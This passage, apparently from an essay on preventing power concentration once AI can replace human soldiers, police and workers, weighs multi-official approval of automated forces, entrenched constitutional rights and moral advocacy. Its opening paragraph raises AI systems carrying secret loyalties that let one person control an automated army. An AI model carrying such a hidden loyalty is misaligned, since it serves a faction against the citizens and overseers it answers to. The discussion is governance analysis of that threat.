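Another remedy is to prevent any one person from controlling an automated army or police force. The law could require several independent officials to approve its use, and outside inspectors could check the software for secret loyalties. Engineers could also design the systems to refuse illegal orders, such as an order to arrest members of parliament. These measures are meant to preserve the protection people have had when soldiers refused to fire on them.

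The main weakness is that the government would have to limit its own power, and much of the work would be secret. A state that feared a foreign attack might also decide that waiting for several approvals was too slow. A country could reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules to forces used at home, where an hour's delay would rarely lose a war. It could also keep enough human soldiers and police to resist a coup, although it would be paying people whom machines could replace.

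### Laws made in advance

Citizens could use the leverage they have now to secure rights they might not be able to win later. A constitution could guarantee elections and a minimum share of national income, and make both guarantees very hard to repeal. France's ministers did something similar in 1848, when they freed the slaves before a new assembly could delay the decision. This remedy relies on institutions tending to outlast the pressure that created them.

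Its main weakness is that a law protects nobody if the people with power decline to enforce it, as Black voters in Louisiana discovered. Laws that are hard to repeal can also make mistakes permanent. Forethought worries about decisions that future generations could not reverse, and a constitution written today would probably ignore digital minds and do little for farm animals. It would be safer to lock in the rules about who takes part in decisions, such as regular elections, than to settle every moral question in advance.

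### Changing what powerful people value

Moral advocacy relies on conviction, and conviction has achieved the most where decision-makers had little to lose from reform. Economic growth could therefore make advocacy more effective. A politician who would not give up a tenth of his country's income for people with no power might give up a hundredth. Advocates could also ask the founders of AI companies to make binding gifts now, while they still depend on employees, courts and customers who can hold them to their promises.

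The main weakness of advocacy is that it would have to persuade whoever ended up with power, and they might have no reason to listen. Forethought notes that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their views. A ruler could do the same with AI, asking it how to achieve his goals without ever asking whether they are good ones. Advocacy will probably work better while many people can still challenge the powerful, as Anderson's argument implies.

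Farm animals could not use any of the other remedies for themselves, so they depend on advocacy most.
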